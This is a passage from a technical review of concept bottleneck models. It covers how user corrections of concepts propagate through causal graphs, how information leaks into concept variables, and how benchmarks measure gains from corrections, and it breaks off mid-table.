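Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoids this by updating on the answer itself. The model assigns each image to a set of hidden classes, each with a typical combination of concepts, and treats the concepts as independent within a class. If $\pi_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability of the user's answer in that class, the correction changes $\pi_k$ to

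$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k\,p_k}{\sum_l \pi_l\,p_l}.$$

Say there are two classes, waterbirds and land birds, and 95% of waterbirds but only 5% of land birds have webbed feet. Entering "webbed" raises a 10% probability of a waterbird to 68% but barely changes a 99% probability.

Park compared the two designs with a hard CBM, which passes yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor and ignores correlations. The tests used the bird photographs from Koh and colleagues' experiments, along with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images of everyday objects and animals. Each correction went to the concept the model was then least sure of. The averages below are over all numbers of corrections, and the stochastic CBM results come from the version that predicts a separate covariance for each image.

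| Label accuracy | Birds, 5 corrections | Birds, average | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 76.8% | 96.0% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
| Stochastic CBM | 87.5% | 98.0% | 83.0% | 48.5% |
| Latent class CBM | 96.9% | 99.3% | 84.5% | 51.0% |

The dataset probably explains much of the large gain after only five corrections on the birds. All its photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so the species is a common cause of all 112 concepts, and a few correct values greatly narrow down which species it is. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Park found that the stochastic CBM's accuracy fell after the first few corrections, because a large change to an uncertain concept can move others in the wrong direction.

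Vandenhirtz and colleagues had found similar advantages over hard CBMs. They also compared their stochastic CBM with an autoregressive CBM, which predicts each concept from the ones before it. The autoregressive model performed as well only when users had corrected nearly all the concepts, and it took about 15 times as long to run.

Both designs require training a new model. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead freeze an existing CBM and train only an added module that predicts the covariance. Training took about 12 minutes on the bird data, against more than two hours for a stochastic CBM. Averaged over all numbers of corrections, the post-hoc model's label accuracy was 96.8%, against 95.5% for the original CBM and 96.7% for the stochastic one, although it was less accurate than the stochastic one after only a few corrections.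 Simulating corrections during training raised the average to 97.0% but took almost four hours. They tested only the bird data. They point out that switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which would help a hospital whose regulator had approved the original model.

A model can also learn the update directly, without assuming a normal distribution or hidden classes. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that takes all the concept values, including the corrected ones, and outputs new values for the rest. It trains the network by simulating corrections on training images and penalising errors in the concept values after each correction.

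They added this network to several kinds of CBM and compared each with the same model without it. For a sequentially trained CBM, correcting every concept on the bird data gave 93.9% accuracy. The model reached that level after about 16 corrections with realignment, compared with about 24 without it. On a dataset of 50 animal classes, reaching 98% took 12 corrections instead of 19. The gain was smaller on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where even correcting all eight concepts left accuracy below 38%.

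The learned update also depends on how users choose which concepts to correct. Singhi and colleagues trained one realignment network on corrections to the most uncertain concepts and another on corrections to randomly chosen concepts. The second network did clearly better when the concepts to correct were chosen at random. In Hurwicz's terms, the update is invariant to some ways of choosing corrections but not others.

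All of these experiments take the corrected values from the dataset's labels, so they measure how well a model uses true information about an image. They don't test hypothetical changes, where the same updates can go wrong. Park illustrates the method with earrings and necklaces, which tend to appear together because some people are dressed up. Entering "earrings" raises the probability of a necklace, as it should when the detector has missed earrings that are in the image. But as Park notes, wearing one does not cause wearing the other, so the update would be wrong if someone wanted to know how the person would look with earrings.

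### Passing changes along a causal graph

Answering hypothetical questions requires knowing which concepts affect which. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, build this into the model as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects among the concepts and the label. An encoder turns the image into a separate vector for each concept. Concepts with no causes in the graph get their values from their vectors alone. Every other concept is a weighted sum of its direct causes,

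$$V_i = \sum_{j \in PA_i} \theta_{ij} V_j,$$

and a small network computes the weights $\theta_{ij}$ from that concept's vector, so they can differ between images. When someone enters a value, the model recomputes the concepts downstream of it and leaves everything upstream unchanged.

De Felice and colleagues treat corrections as a special case of do-operations, which throws away evidence about causes. Imagine a model in which lung cancer causes coughing, and a patient whose cough the detector has missed. Suppose 5% of similar patients have lung cancer, and that 80% of those with it cough, compared with 20% of those without. Learning about the cough should raise the probability of cancer to

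$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 17\%.$$

A model that treats the correction as a do-operation leaves the probability at 5%, which would be right if somebody had made the patient cough.

De Felice and colleagues compared their causal model with standard CBMs, stochastic CBMs and concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector. The data came from five published causal networks, coloured digits, faces, birds and chest x-rays. Before any corrections, the causal model was about as accurate as the others (on the x-rays, for example, 80.5% compared with 78.4% for the stochastic CBM). They then corrected concepts from the top of the graph downwards and measured accuracy on the concepts and label below. The causal model improved more than the others, with fewer corrections.

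I don't think this shows that corrections should work like do-operations. For a concept with no causes, conditioning on it and setting it give the same predictions about its effects, provided there is no hidden common cause. The model discards evidence about upstream concepts, and this test does not score those concepts.

They do address a hypothetical question in another experiment, which uses an invented hiring process for actors. A biased manager counts only attractive applicants as qualified, and being qualified affects who should be hired. Setting "qualified" by force should stop attractiveness from affecting the hiring prediction. That effect fell to exactly zero in the causal model but rose from 12.3% to 21.9% in a standard CBM with a linear label predictor. The causal model gives zero by design because its graph contains no other path from attractiveness to hiring. Zero is also the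 correct answer here, because the experimenters defined the hiring process themselves.

Hypothetical changes raise another difficulty because the image shows the world before the change. Chen and Zhao (2026) explain in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* that predicting the other concepts for a particular image requires knowing how the image depends on the concepts. They approximate this prediction by multiplying two distributions, each raised to a power that sets its influence. One is the detector's prediction with the edited concept fixed, which uses the image but ignores the graph. The other is what the graph implies for an average case after the change, which ignores the image.

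On ordinary test data, this method did about as well as stochastic CBMs and De Felice and colleagues' model. When Chen and Zhao turned the images upside down, it beat the second-best model by 23% on an addition task with handwritten digits after one correction, and by 24% on faces after two. But the flip cut the detectors' concept accuracy on the digits from over 92% to below 20%, and Chen and Zhao gave the graph 90% of the weight. Much of the gain may therefore come from relying less on detectors that had become inaccurate.

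Chen and Zhao's graph component can compute both $P(c_k \mid c_j)$ and $P(c_k \mid do(c_j))$ exactly, so a designer could offer users one button for "the model got this wrong" and another for "what if this were different?". Chen and Zhao use the do-operation for both.

In concept reasoning models (CREAM), the designer chooses the graph. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a list of which concepts may influence which others and which labels, then set every forbidden connection in the network to zero. In their clothing example, "clothes" influences "tops", which influences "T-shirt". An optional side-channel carries image information that the concepts miss, and correcting a concept does not change what this channel carries.

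CREAM's concepts influence one another through hidden inputs. To pass on a correction, the model computes the hidden input that would have produced the entered value, then runs forward again. Correcting "webbed feet" changes "swims" if the arrow runs from feet to swimming, but not if it runs the other way. Designers can also draw two-way arrows between concepts that are merely correlated, so that correcting either one changes the other. Some links in the same model can thus behave like conditioning and others like do-operations.

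Kalampalikis and colleagues tested CREAM on clothing, birds and faces. Before corrections, it classified 72.9% of birds correctly, compared with 73.8% for a standard CBM and 70.6% for a stochastic one. On faces, it scored 80.9%, compared with 76.2% for De Felice and colleagues' model. CREAM's accuracy rose steadily with corrections. On the two versions of the clothing task, it peaked after six or nine corrections, matching the number of concepts that feed the label directly in each version. De Felice and colleagues' model barely improved on faces until users had corrected more than five of the seven concepts. The concepts corrected in these comparisons feed CREAM's label directly, so the results provide little evidence of how well it passes changes between concepts.

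### Graphs that may be wrong

One objection to all these models is that somebody has to supply the arrows. Data on webbed feet and swimming cannot show which way the arrow points, because "webbing causes swimming" and "swimming causes webbing" can both produce the same percentages. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the general point that several graphs can encode the same pattern of independence among variables.

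De Felice and colleagues know this, so they combine two sources. A search algorithm finds a graph that fits the data and leaves an arrow undirected where the data do not determine its direction. A language model then reads retrieved documents and either chooses a direction or deletes the link, taking the most frequent of ten answers. They checked the results against the five published networks:

| Network | True arrows | Wrong after data search | Wrong after language model |
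|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (car insurance) | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

These graphs are much closer to the truth than a standard CBM's, in which every concept points directly at the label. On Hailfinder, for example, the standard graph has 117 wrong arrows. But the language model made little difference on the larger networks. It helped most on Sachs, where De Felice and colleagues supplied the documents themselves. Those documents apparently included the paper that the network came from, and a hospital investigating an open medical question would have no such paper.

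A wrong arrow can also go unnoticed, because it need not reduce accuracy. De Felice and colleagues report that their model predicts labels about as well with the learned graph as with the true one, and they prove that it can approximate any relationship between image and label whatever graph it uses. They present these results as strengths, but the results also mean that good predictions are no evidence that the arrows are right. Similarly, good forecasts did not show that the economic models Lucas criticised were right.

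Accuracy is more sensitive to the graph in some designs. Kalampalikis and colleagues also tested causal concept graph models, a related type that can either learn a graph or use one supplied by the designer. On the clothing task with the smaller set of concepts, accuracy was 68.8% with a learned graph and 90.7% with a supplied one. On faces, the two were almost equal. Accuracy may therefore reveal a bad graph in some models, but it isn't a reliable test.

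*Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that someone could deliberately use a wrong graph to hide bias. In the hiring example, a company could leave out a direct arrow from attractiveness to hiring. Setting "qualified" would then reduce the measured effect to zero even if managers still favoured attractive applicants.

### Causal opacity and causal reliability

De Felice and colleagues call a model causally transparent to a user who can understand the causal structure of its decisions, and causally opaque to one who cannot. A model is causally reliable if that structure is consistent with how the world works. Their example is a model that uses two concepts, number and colour, to decide whether a coloured digit is odd or even. The model is transparent because anyone can see that its answer depends on both concepts, but it is unreliable because colour has nothing to do with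 whether a number is odd.

In the paper's test, models were trained on digits where every odd number was green, and then the colours were reversed. All the models made mistakes at first. In the paper's own model, the language model had removed the link between colour and parity, and correcting the number raised accuracy to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model. The other models had kept the link and still relied partly on colour.

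Transparency lets a user predict what an edit will do inside the model. Kalampalikis and colleagues aim for this and say explicitly that they do not aim for causal consistency. Their graph for detecting smiles has arrows from "high cheekbones" to "narrow eyes" and from facial features to "smiling". In real faces, the causation more plausibly runs the other way, with smiling lifting the cheeks and narrowing the eyes. The graph can still help the model recognise smiles, and a user can follow every step, but it would not reliably predict what happens when someone's eyes narrow in bright sunlight.

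Reliability requires evidence from outside the model. According to *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025), a graph's arrows correspond to what people ordinarily call causes if the graph's predictions about interventions match what we would expect from intervening in the real system. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) requires a reliable model, separate from the classifier, of how the concepts affect one another in the real world.

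Even correct arrows may not be enough to predict the effect of an intervention. De Felice and colleagues claim only to approximate the results of the true equations, not to recover the equations themselves. Suppose webbed feet help birds swim a little, but ancestry accounts for most of the correlation and is missing from the graph. The arrow from "webbed feet" to "swims" is then correct, but a model fitted to the data will predict that 90% of sparrows would swim if they had webbed feet.

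## Concept variables that carry extra information

A causal graph with correct arrows between concepts is of little use if the variable labelled "webbed feet" also carries other information. A detector can mark webbed feet correctly in every photograph and still give higher scores to birds on water than to birds on grass. Overwriting the score then erases the background information along with the old concept value, and the label predictor may depend on both.

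A CBM's training objective rewards each variable for predicting its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that this objective does not stop the variable from also encoding other information, and in the worst case it could encode the entire image.

Write $X$ for the input, $C_j$ for the true value of concept $j$ and $Z_j$ for the variable that predicts it. The variable leaks if

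$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) > 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means "for someone who already knows $C_j$". Leakage is zero only if the variable behaves the same way on all images that share a concept value. Since the detector computes $Z_j$ from the image alone, everything the variable carries about the image splits into two parts:

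$$I(Z_j; X) = I(Z_j; C_j) + I(Z_j; X \mid C_j).$$

The first term is information about the concept, and the second is leakage.

### How a perfect detector can leak

Take a concept $c$ and a hidden factor $n$ that nobody has put on the concept list. Each is present in half of all images, and they are independent. A detector produces these outputs:

| Concept $c$ | Hidden factor $n$ | Detector output | Value after correction |
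|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Thresholding the output at 0.5 always gives the right concept. Suppose the label equals $n$. The concept doesn't help predict it, but a flexible label predictor can learn that outputs of 0.9 and 0.4 go with one label and 0.6 and 0.1 with the other, and so always be right. Given $c$, the output determines $n$ exactly, so the variable leaks one full bit.

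A user now checks every image, agrees with the detector each time and enters the true concept values. The label predictor receives a 1 for both kinds of image that contain the concept, so any label it gives is right for only half of them. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although no concept value has changed.

Joint training can favour such a detector because it minimises the sum of the label error and $\lambda$ times the concept error. The usual measure of error for yes-or-no predictions is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A variable that holds only $c$ can have a concept error of zero, but the label prediction is then no better than chance, with an error of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The leaky outputs have an average concept error of 0.31 and allow a label error near zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total whenever $\lambda$ is below about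 2.2.

Raising $\lambda$ further makes the code subtler. Outputs of 0.999, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.001 distinguish the same four cases with an average concept error of 0.0055, and this code is worthwhile for any $\lambda$ up to about 125. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) reports experiments consistent with this. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ increased but levelled off above zero, and at very high values the models began to learn the label badly.

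Training favors putting extra information in the concept variables when the listed concepts do not determine the label, as is normal outside textbook datasets. Parisini and colleagues found that this can also happen when the concepts do determine the label but the label predictor is too simple to compute it from them. They defined a label from six properties of computer-generated shapes, using a rule that no linear predictor can reproduce exactly. A linear predictor given the true concepts reached 85.9% accuracy. One trained jointly with a concept detector reached 99.8%, because the detector did the missing part of the calculation and passed the result through the concept variables.

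### Measuring leakage

Leakage is hard to measure directly because an image contains so much information, so Almudévar and colleagues withhold some known attributes from the concept list and test whether the concept variables reveal them. They train one classifier to predict a withheld attribute from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts together with the model's variables. They measure retained information as the reduction in uncertainty from the first classifier to the second, divided by the total uncertainty about the attribute. In the example above, it would be 100%.

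The experiments used five datasets: Shapes3D and MPI3D, which contain computer-generated or laboratory images of simple objects, CIFAR-10, the bird photographs, and a set of 50 animal classes. Standard CBMs retained 18% to 28% of the withheld information on the simple objects and CIFAR-10, but only 3.8% on the birds and 1.4% on the animals. An ordinary network trained without concepts retained 3.8% on the birds and 1.5% on the animals, so concept training had removed almost nothing on those two datasets.

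On Shapes3D, a standard CBM's concept variables kept 20.6% of the information about the scene's orientation, although orientation had no bearing on the label. Leakage can therefore occur even when training does not reward it.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by its relevance to the label. Their score for concept $j$ is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_j; y) - I(c_j; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label $y$. The score is zero if the predicted concept is no more informative about the label than the true one. It is 1 in the example above, where the true concept is worthless and the output is perfect. A companion score compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true ones do. Parisini and colleagues illustrate this with cancer, where a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) is correlated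 with its stage (how far it has spread). A variable for grade that also encodes stage could mislead a doctor who needs to assess them separately.

Accuracy measured before any concepts are replaced would not reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues compared two models of the same shapes, one trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When all six concepts were replaced with their true values, the first model still got every label right, while the second model's accuracy dropped to about 33%. The leakage scores distinguished the two models, and across six datasets the correlation between the label-based score and the accuracy lost after full correction ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

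A low score can still be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the label-based score for four designs. An energy-based CBM scored lowest, at 0.002 compared with 0.052 for a standard CBM, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept variables could be free of extra information and still have little effect on the label it predicts.

Park uses a test that would detect such a bypass. The concept labels are shuffled among the training images, so they carry no information about any particular image. A model that still learns to classify well must be getting its information some other way. Park's latent class model showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" CBM, which takes continuous concept scores from a pretrained image-and-text model, leaked strongly.

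### Making each variable hold only its concept

Leakage also makes it unclear what number a correction should enter. Images that share a concept value can produce many different scores, and Bayes' rule gives their distribution:

$$p(z_j \mid c_j) = \frac{p(c_j \mid z_j)\,p(z_j)}{p(c_j)}.$$

Almudévar and colleagues object that the percentile rule for entering yes-or-no corrections violates Bayes' rule because it does not account for which scores occur when the concept is present. As a result, entering "present" for a rare concept such as webbed feet can give an image a score typical of images without webbed feet.

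The minimal CBM is designed to remove this extra information by giving each score a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the score and its target, with a weight $\gamma$ that the designer chooses. The detector can avoid the penalty only by giving the same score to every image with the same concept value. The model also adds random noise to each score during training, which obscures fine distinctions like the one between 0.999 and 0.99. Someone correcting a concept then sets its score to 3 or −3, which is close to the values the label predictor received throughout training.

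The table compares a standard CBM with a minimal CBM at the highest of the three penalties they tried.

| Dataset | Retained, standard | Retained, minimal | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
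| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point, so the drop in label accuracy came mostly from removing other information. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop is not a drawback. On the two sets of simple objects, the listed concepts are nearly irrelevant to the label, and the standard CBM's near-perfect accuracy gave the false impression that it predicted the label from those concepts.

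The remedy worked much less well on CIFAR-10, where the highest penalty removed only about a twentieth of the retained information and still lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied images.

Their results also show that the measure can miss extra information. With the lowest penalty on Shapes3D, the retained share was only 2.5%, yet the model classified every image correctly, whereas the concepts alone would give about 30% accuracy. The concept variables must therefore have carried the label. The measure missed the label because it tests only for the withheld attributes, the colours of the floor and the wall.

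A simpler solution is to use hard concepts, which the model rounds to yes or no before passing them to the label predictor. The predictor then cannot use the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. In the worked example, a hard model would be 50% accurate from the start, and a user who agreed with the detector would change nothing. On Shapes3D, two designs that pass hard values to the label predictor both scored 29.7%, about the same as the minimal CBM. Their underlying scores still leaked information, but the label predictor had no access to those scores.

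Rounding guarantees that concepts carry no extra information only if the detector is trained separately from the label predictor. If the two are trained together, the detector can learn to mark a concept wrongly on certain images because the error helps predict the label. Rounding reduces accuracy only slightly when the concepts are sufficient and the label predictor is flexible enough. Parisini and colleagues found that models using rounded concepts were about as accurate as those using probabilities in most of their tests, with a clear disadvantage only when the label predictor was too simple.

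Another approach penalises the total information that the concepts carry about the image. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) add such a penalty to six kinds of CBM in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. The penalty applies to wanted information as well as leakage, so they rely on the other terms in the objective to protect the wanted information.

Their models generally became more accurate, unlike the minimal CBM. The accuracy of a jointly trained CBM that passes on probabilities rose from 70.8% to 72.7% on the birds, and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on a third dataset of everyday objects and animals. An impurity score, which measures how well each concept variable predicts the other concepts, fell from 4.69 to 2.00 on the birds.

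Less leakage is a doubtful explanation for these gains. Parisini and colleagues found that the impurity score is well above zero even for separately trained hard models, which cannot leak, and that it varies widely when recalculated for the same model. Galliamov and colleagues report a score of 3.77 for such a hard model, higher than the score of their penalised model. They also found that standard CBMs carried more information about the image with the penalty than without it, which they attribute to standard CBMs discarding useful information indiscriminately. That may be right, but it means that these models did not improve by carrying less information about the image, which is what the penalty was meant to achieve.

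### Leakage on unfamiliar images

The extra information discussed so far was accurate, but a noisy x-ray or a blurred photograph can corrupt it, and it then interferes with corrections in a different way. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem mainly in concept embedding models.

These models compute two vectors from the image for each concept, $c_i^{+}$ for "present" and $c_i^{-}$ for "absent", and pass on a mixture weighted by the predicted probability $\hat{p}_i$:

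$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,c_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\,c_i^{-}.$$

A correction sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors. The selected vector still depends on the image, so the correction keeps the extra information, which helps on ordinary photographs. With only a quarter of the bird concepts available and no corrections, a concept embedding model reached 74.4%, compared with 56.5% for a standard CBM.

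On a noisy photograph, the concept vectors move outside the range the label predictor learned to handle. Even if a user corrects every concept, the label predictor still receives distorted vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Standard CBMs avoid it because a correction replaces the variable with a constant, so once a user has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives nothing from the noisy image.

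They propose a minimum standard for corrections: a model should do at least as well as an ideal classifier that sees the corrected concepts and nothing else. To meet it without giving up the extra information, they designed MixCEM, which splits each vector into a fixed part $\bar{c}_i$ and a part $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image:

$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar{c}_i^{\pm} + \bigl(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\bigr)\,r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

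$H$ is the detector's uncertainty in bits. The image-dependent part keeps 92% of its strength when the detector is 99% sure of a concept, but only 3% when the detector is 60% sure. Detectors were less certain on noisy images, so the model relies more on the fixed vectors for those images. Training also removes some of the image-dependent parts at random and penalises errors the model makes when it predicts labels from the fixed parts alone.

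On clean images, MixCEM was about as accurate as the concept embedding model (74.5% on the reduced set of bird concepts). With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM's accuracy was only 29.7% and the concept embedding model's was 24.1%. The difference was larger after corrections, with MixCEM outperforming the concept embedding model by up to about 48% on noisy animal images with a tenth of the concepts available. Among the models that could make up for missing concepts, MixCEM was the only one that usually met the minimum standard, although it fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on celebrity faces.

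MixCEM was also more accurate when the background was misleading. In one version of the bird data, each species appears against a characteristic background during training but not during testing. When the concept list was incomplete and every available concept had been corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 points more accurate than a concept embedding model trained to handle corrections. Its protection depends on the detector becoming less certain when an image is unfamiliar, and on the user still recognising the concepts. Even when fully corrected, it did not always match its accuracy on clean images.

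### Detectors that use the wrong part of the image

A variable can be free of leakage and still be computed from something other than its concept. Suppose every bird in a dataset has a tail the same colour as its body, and a detector computes "black tail" from the body. Its output always equals the true concept value, so $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$ is zero, even though the detector doesn't use the tail.

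In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) tested for this separately from leakage. A detector respects locality if its prediction depends only on the part of the image needed to determine the concept. On the bird photographs, the researchers blacked out the body part that a concept refers to. This changed the prediction by an average of 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.107 for blacking out an unrelated part. In one photograph, hiding the tail left the predicted tail colour unchanged. The gap was wider in everyday scenes with objects such as bowls and spoons, at 0.144 against 0.095.

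Correlated concepts are an obvious cause. If every fruit in a dataset is a cherry, "red fruit" and "round fruit" always occur together, so accuracy on that dataset can't show which one a detector has learned. More varied combinations of concepts helped in the experiments. But Raman and colleagues found the same failure in artificial images where each shape, a triangle or a square, was independent of the others, so looking elsewhere in the image couldn't make a detector more accurate.

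Those images came from a search that kept a shape's own pixels fixed and changed the rest of the picture to alter the prediction as much as possible. Although all the detectors had perfect accuracy on normal images, the search moved their predictions by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 for the deepest detectors. Training on such altered images did not solve the problem. A camera would never produce these worst-case images, so the masking results are a better guide to ordinary use.

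An edit bypasses the detector, but the detector's error can still affect the result through the label predictor. In sequential and joint training, the label predictor learns what "black tail" implies from a variable that tracks the colour of the whole bird. If a user corrects the tail of a white bird to black, the label predictor may respond as if the whole bird were black. Removing leakage from the variable would not prevent this, because the tail and the whole bird were always the same colour in the training images.

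### Keeping the extra information in a separate channel

If the listed concepts are not enough to predict the label, a model must either use other information or be less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that it should usually use the other information. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, since annotation is expensive and nobody can anticipate everything a future task will require. A model limited to the listed concepts cannot fully explain the label either, and it makes more mistakes.

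Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if a residual part of the model keeps all the label-relevant information in the image that the concepts lack, and each concept's contribution is confined to the variable that a correction changes. A hybrid CBM can hold the residual information in unnamed variables and the concepts' contributions in named ones, because its label predictor receives both.

This arrangement suits the test of whether an edit acts on a concept, because that test requires the rest of the input to stay unchanged. In the worked example, overwriting the leaky output destroyed the information about $n$. If $n$ had its own variable, correcting $c$ would not change it, and accuracy would stay at 100%. Almudévar and colleagues, who want the named variables to carry no extra information, suggest the same extension to their minimal CBM.

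The label predictor may learn to rely on the added channel and ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a training penalty for label errors made when all concepts have their true values. The test on the bird photographs used 500 unnamed variables and only 22 of the 112 concepts. The hybrid model classified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without the extra variables, and its concept predictions were almost as good as the CBM's. Its label accuracy also rose as users corrected more concepts.

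The two models also used the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five variables with the largest weights in each label predictor, and on average 4.3 were the same. Two independently trained CBMs that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.5, while a hybrid model without the extra penalty shared 2.0 with the independent one. This is good evidence that the penalty keeps the named concepts in use, though large weights on them do not show what the 500 unnamed variables contribute. Parisini and colleagues note that in high-stakes settings, no general method yet exists for interpreting such channels or including them safely.

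Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) present the main technical challenge to this position in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that both conditions can hold, one exactly and the other as closely as one likes, while correcting a concept still increases the label error by any amount. This can happen because the label predictor learns from combinations of concept values and unnamed variables that occur together, and changing the concept while holding the unnamed variables fixed can produce a combination that was absent from its training data. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the variables alone could guarantee useful corrections, since the label predictor matters too, so the proof weakens the position less than it might seem to.

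A more practical objection is that the penalty covers the case where a user has corrected every concept, but a real user corrects only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different selections of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the penalty, correcting all 50 reduced the average label error slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error rose at some point above its level with no corrections.

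These increases were usually small. Verghese and colleagues reduced them by more than 90% by adding a further penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept makes the label prediction worse. Label accuracy fell by only a tenth of a percentage point, but 51.4% of the orders still included a point where a user would have done better not to intervene.

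## How much corrected concepts improve predictions

Because true information can make a prediction worse, researchers measure how much corrections help. They replace the model's predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset's annotations and compare label accuracy before and after. This has been the standard test since Koh and colleagues used it in 2020 on knee x-rays and bird photographs.

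### Knee x-rays and birds

The severity grade for the x-rays runs from 0 to 3, and the models' root-mean-square error was a little over 0.4 before any corrections. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered it to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had improved predictions most on a separate set of x-rays.

The way they trained a model affected both its starting accuracy and how much it gained:

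| Training | What the label predictor learns from | X-ray error before corrections | Bird error before corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predictions of a finished detector | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predictions of a detector that is still learning | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The independent model was the least accurate of the three on the x-rays, but it became the most accurate when Koh and colleagues corrected all ten concepts. The other two label predictors had adapted to the detector's mistakes, as in the earlier bone spur example. Corrections also helped the independent model most on the birds.

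Corrections could fail completely in joint models. One x-ray model, trained with $\lambda = 0.01$ to prioritize predicting the label far above predicting the concepts, became slightly worse when it received the true concepts. On the birds, corrections did not help the joint model that passed on raw scores, although it was the most accurate of the three before correction.

Koh and colleagues were puzzled that corrections helped less when they replaced the three-layer label predictor for the x-rays with a single linear layer. This happened even with independent training, where both models used the same detector and both label predictors had learned from true concepts. The two models also had similar accuracy before corrections. Koh and colleagues concluded that a model's label accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how much it will benefit from corrections.

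The number of corrections needed also matters, since a busy user will make only a few. The bird models needed several corrections before accuracy rose much, partly because Koh and colleagues chose concepts at random and many were irrelevant to the bird in question. Galliamov and colleagues found that hard CBMs eventually became very accurate but improved slowly over the first few corrections.

### A task with a known rule

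These failures are hard to explain on real datasets, because the fault could lie in the model, the list of concepts or the annotations. The benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* avoid this problem by generating images from a known rule. In one, a model classifies small pictures of fictional robots as "Glorp" or "Drent".

Let $n$ be the number of these five features that a robot has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. Its score is

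$$s = 6n + 8\,[\text{pointy feet}] - 3\,[\text{knees}] - 2\,[\text{elbows}] - 16.5,$$

where each bracket is 1 if the robot has the feature and 0 if not. The robot is a Glorp with probability $\sigma(4.2\,s)$. Half of all robots are Glorps, and someone who knew every feature could classify 99% of them correctly.

The researchers gave the models five different sets of concepts:

- The right concepts are the seven features in the rule other than elbows, which the researchers deliberately left out.
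- The discovered concepts are those that annotators might list after seeing a sample of robots. They replace "pointy feet" with the six specific foot types in the training images.
- The machine-labelled concepts are the discovered ones, but with labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image.
- In the remaining two sets, a language model wrote the concepts or CLIP ranked single words.

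The researchers compared a standard CBM with a concept embedding model, a probabilistic CBM and an energy-based CBM. The probabilistic CBM represents each concept by a distribution over vectors, and the energy-based CBM predicts the label from the image until someone corrects a concept. The standard CBM's label predictor learned from true concept values, as in independent training. For the three automated concept sets, the researchers replaced the standard CBM with a label-free one, which uses continuous scores.

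They corrected only those robots for which a correction had a good chance of changing the prediction. The table gives accuracy before corrections and after correcting every concept of those robots with the dataset's labels. An ordinary network trained to predict the label directly from the image reached 88% accuracy.

| Concept set | Standard or label-free CBM | Concept embedding | Probabilistic | Energy-based |
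|---|---|---|---|---|
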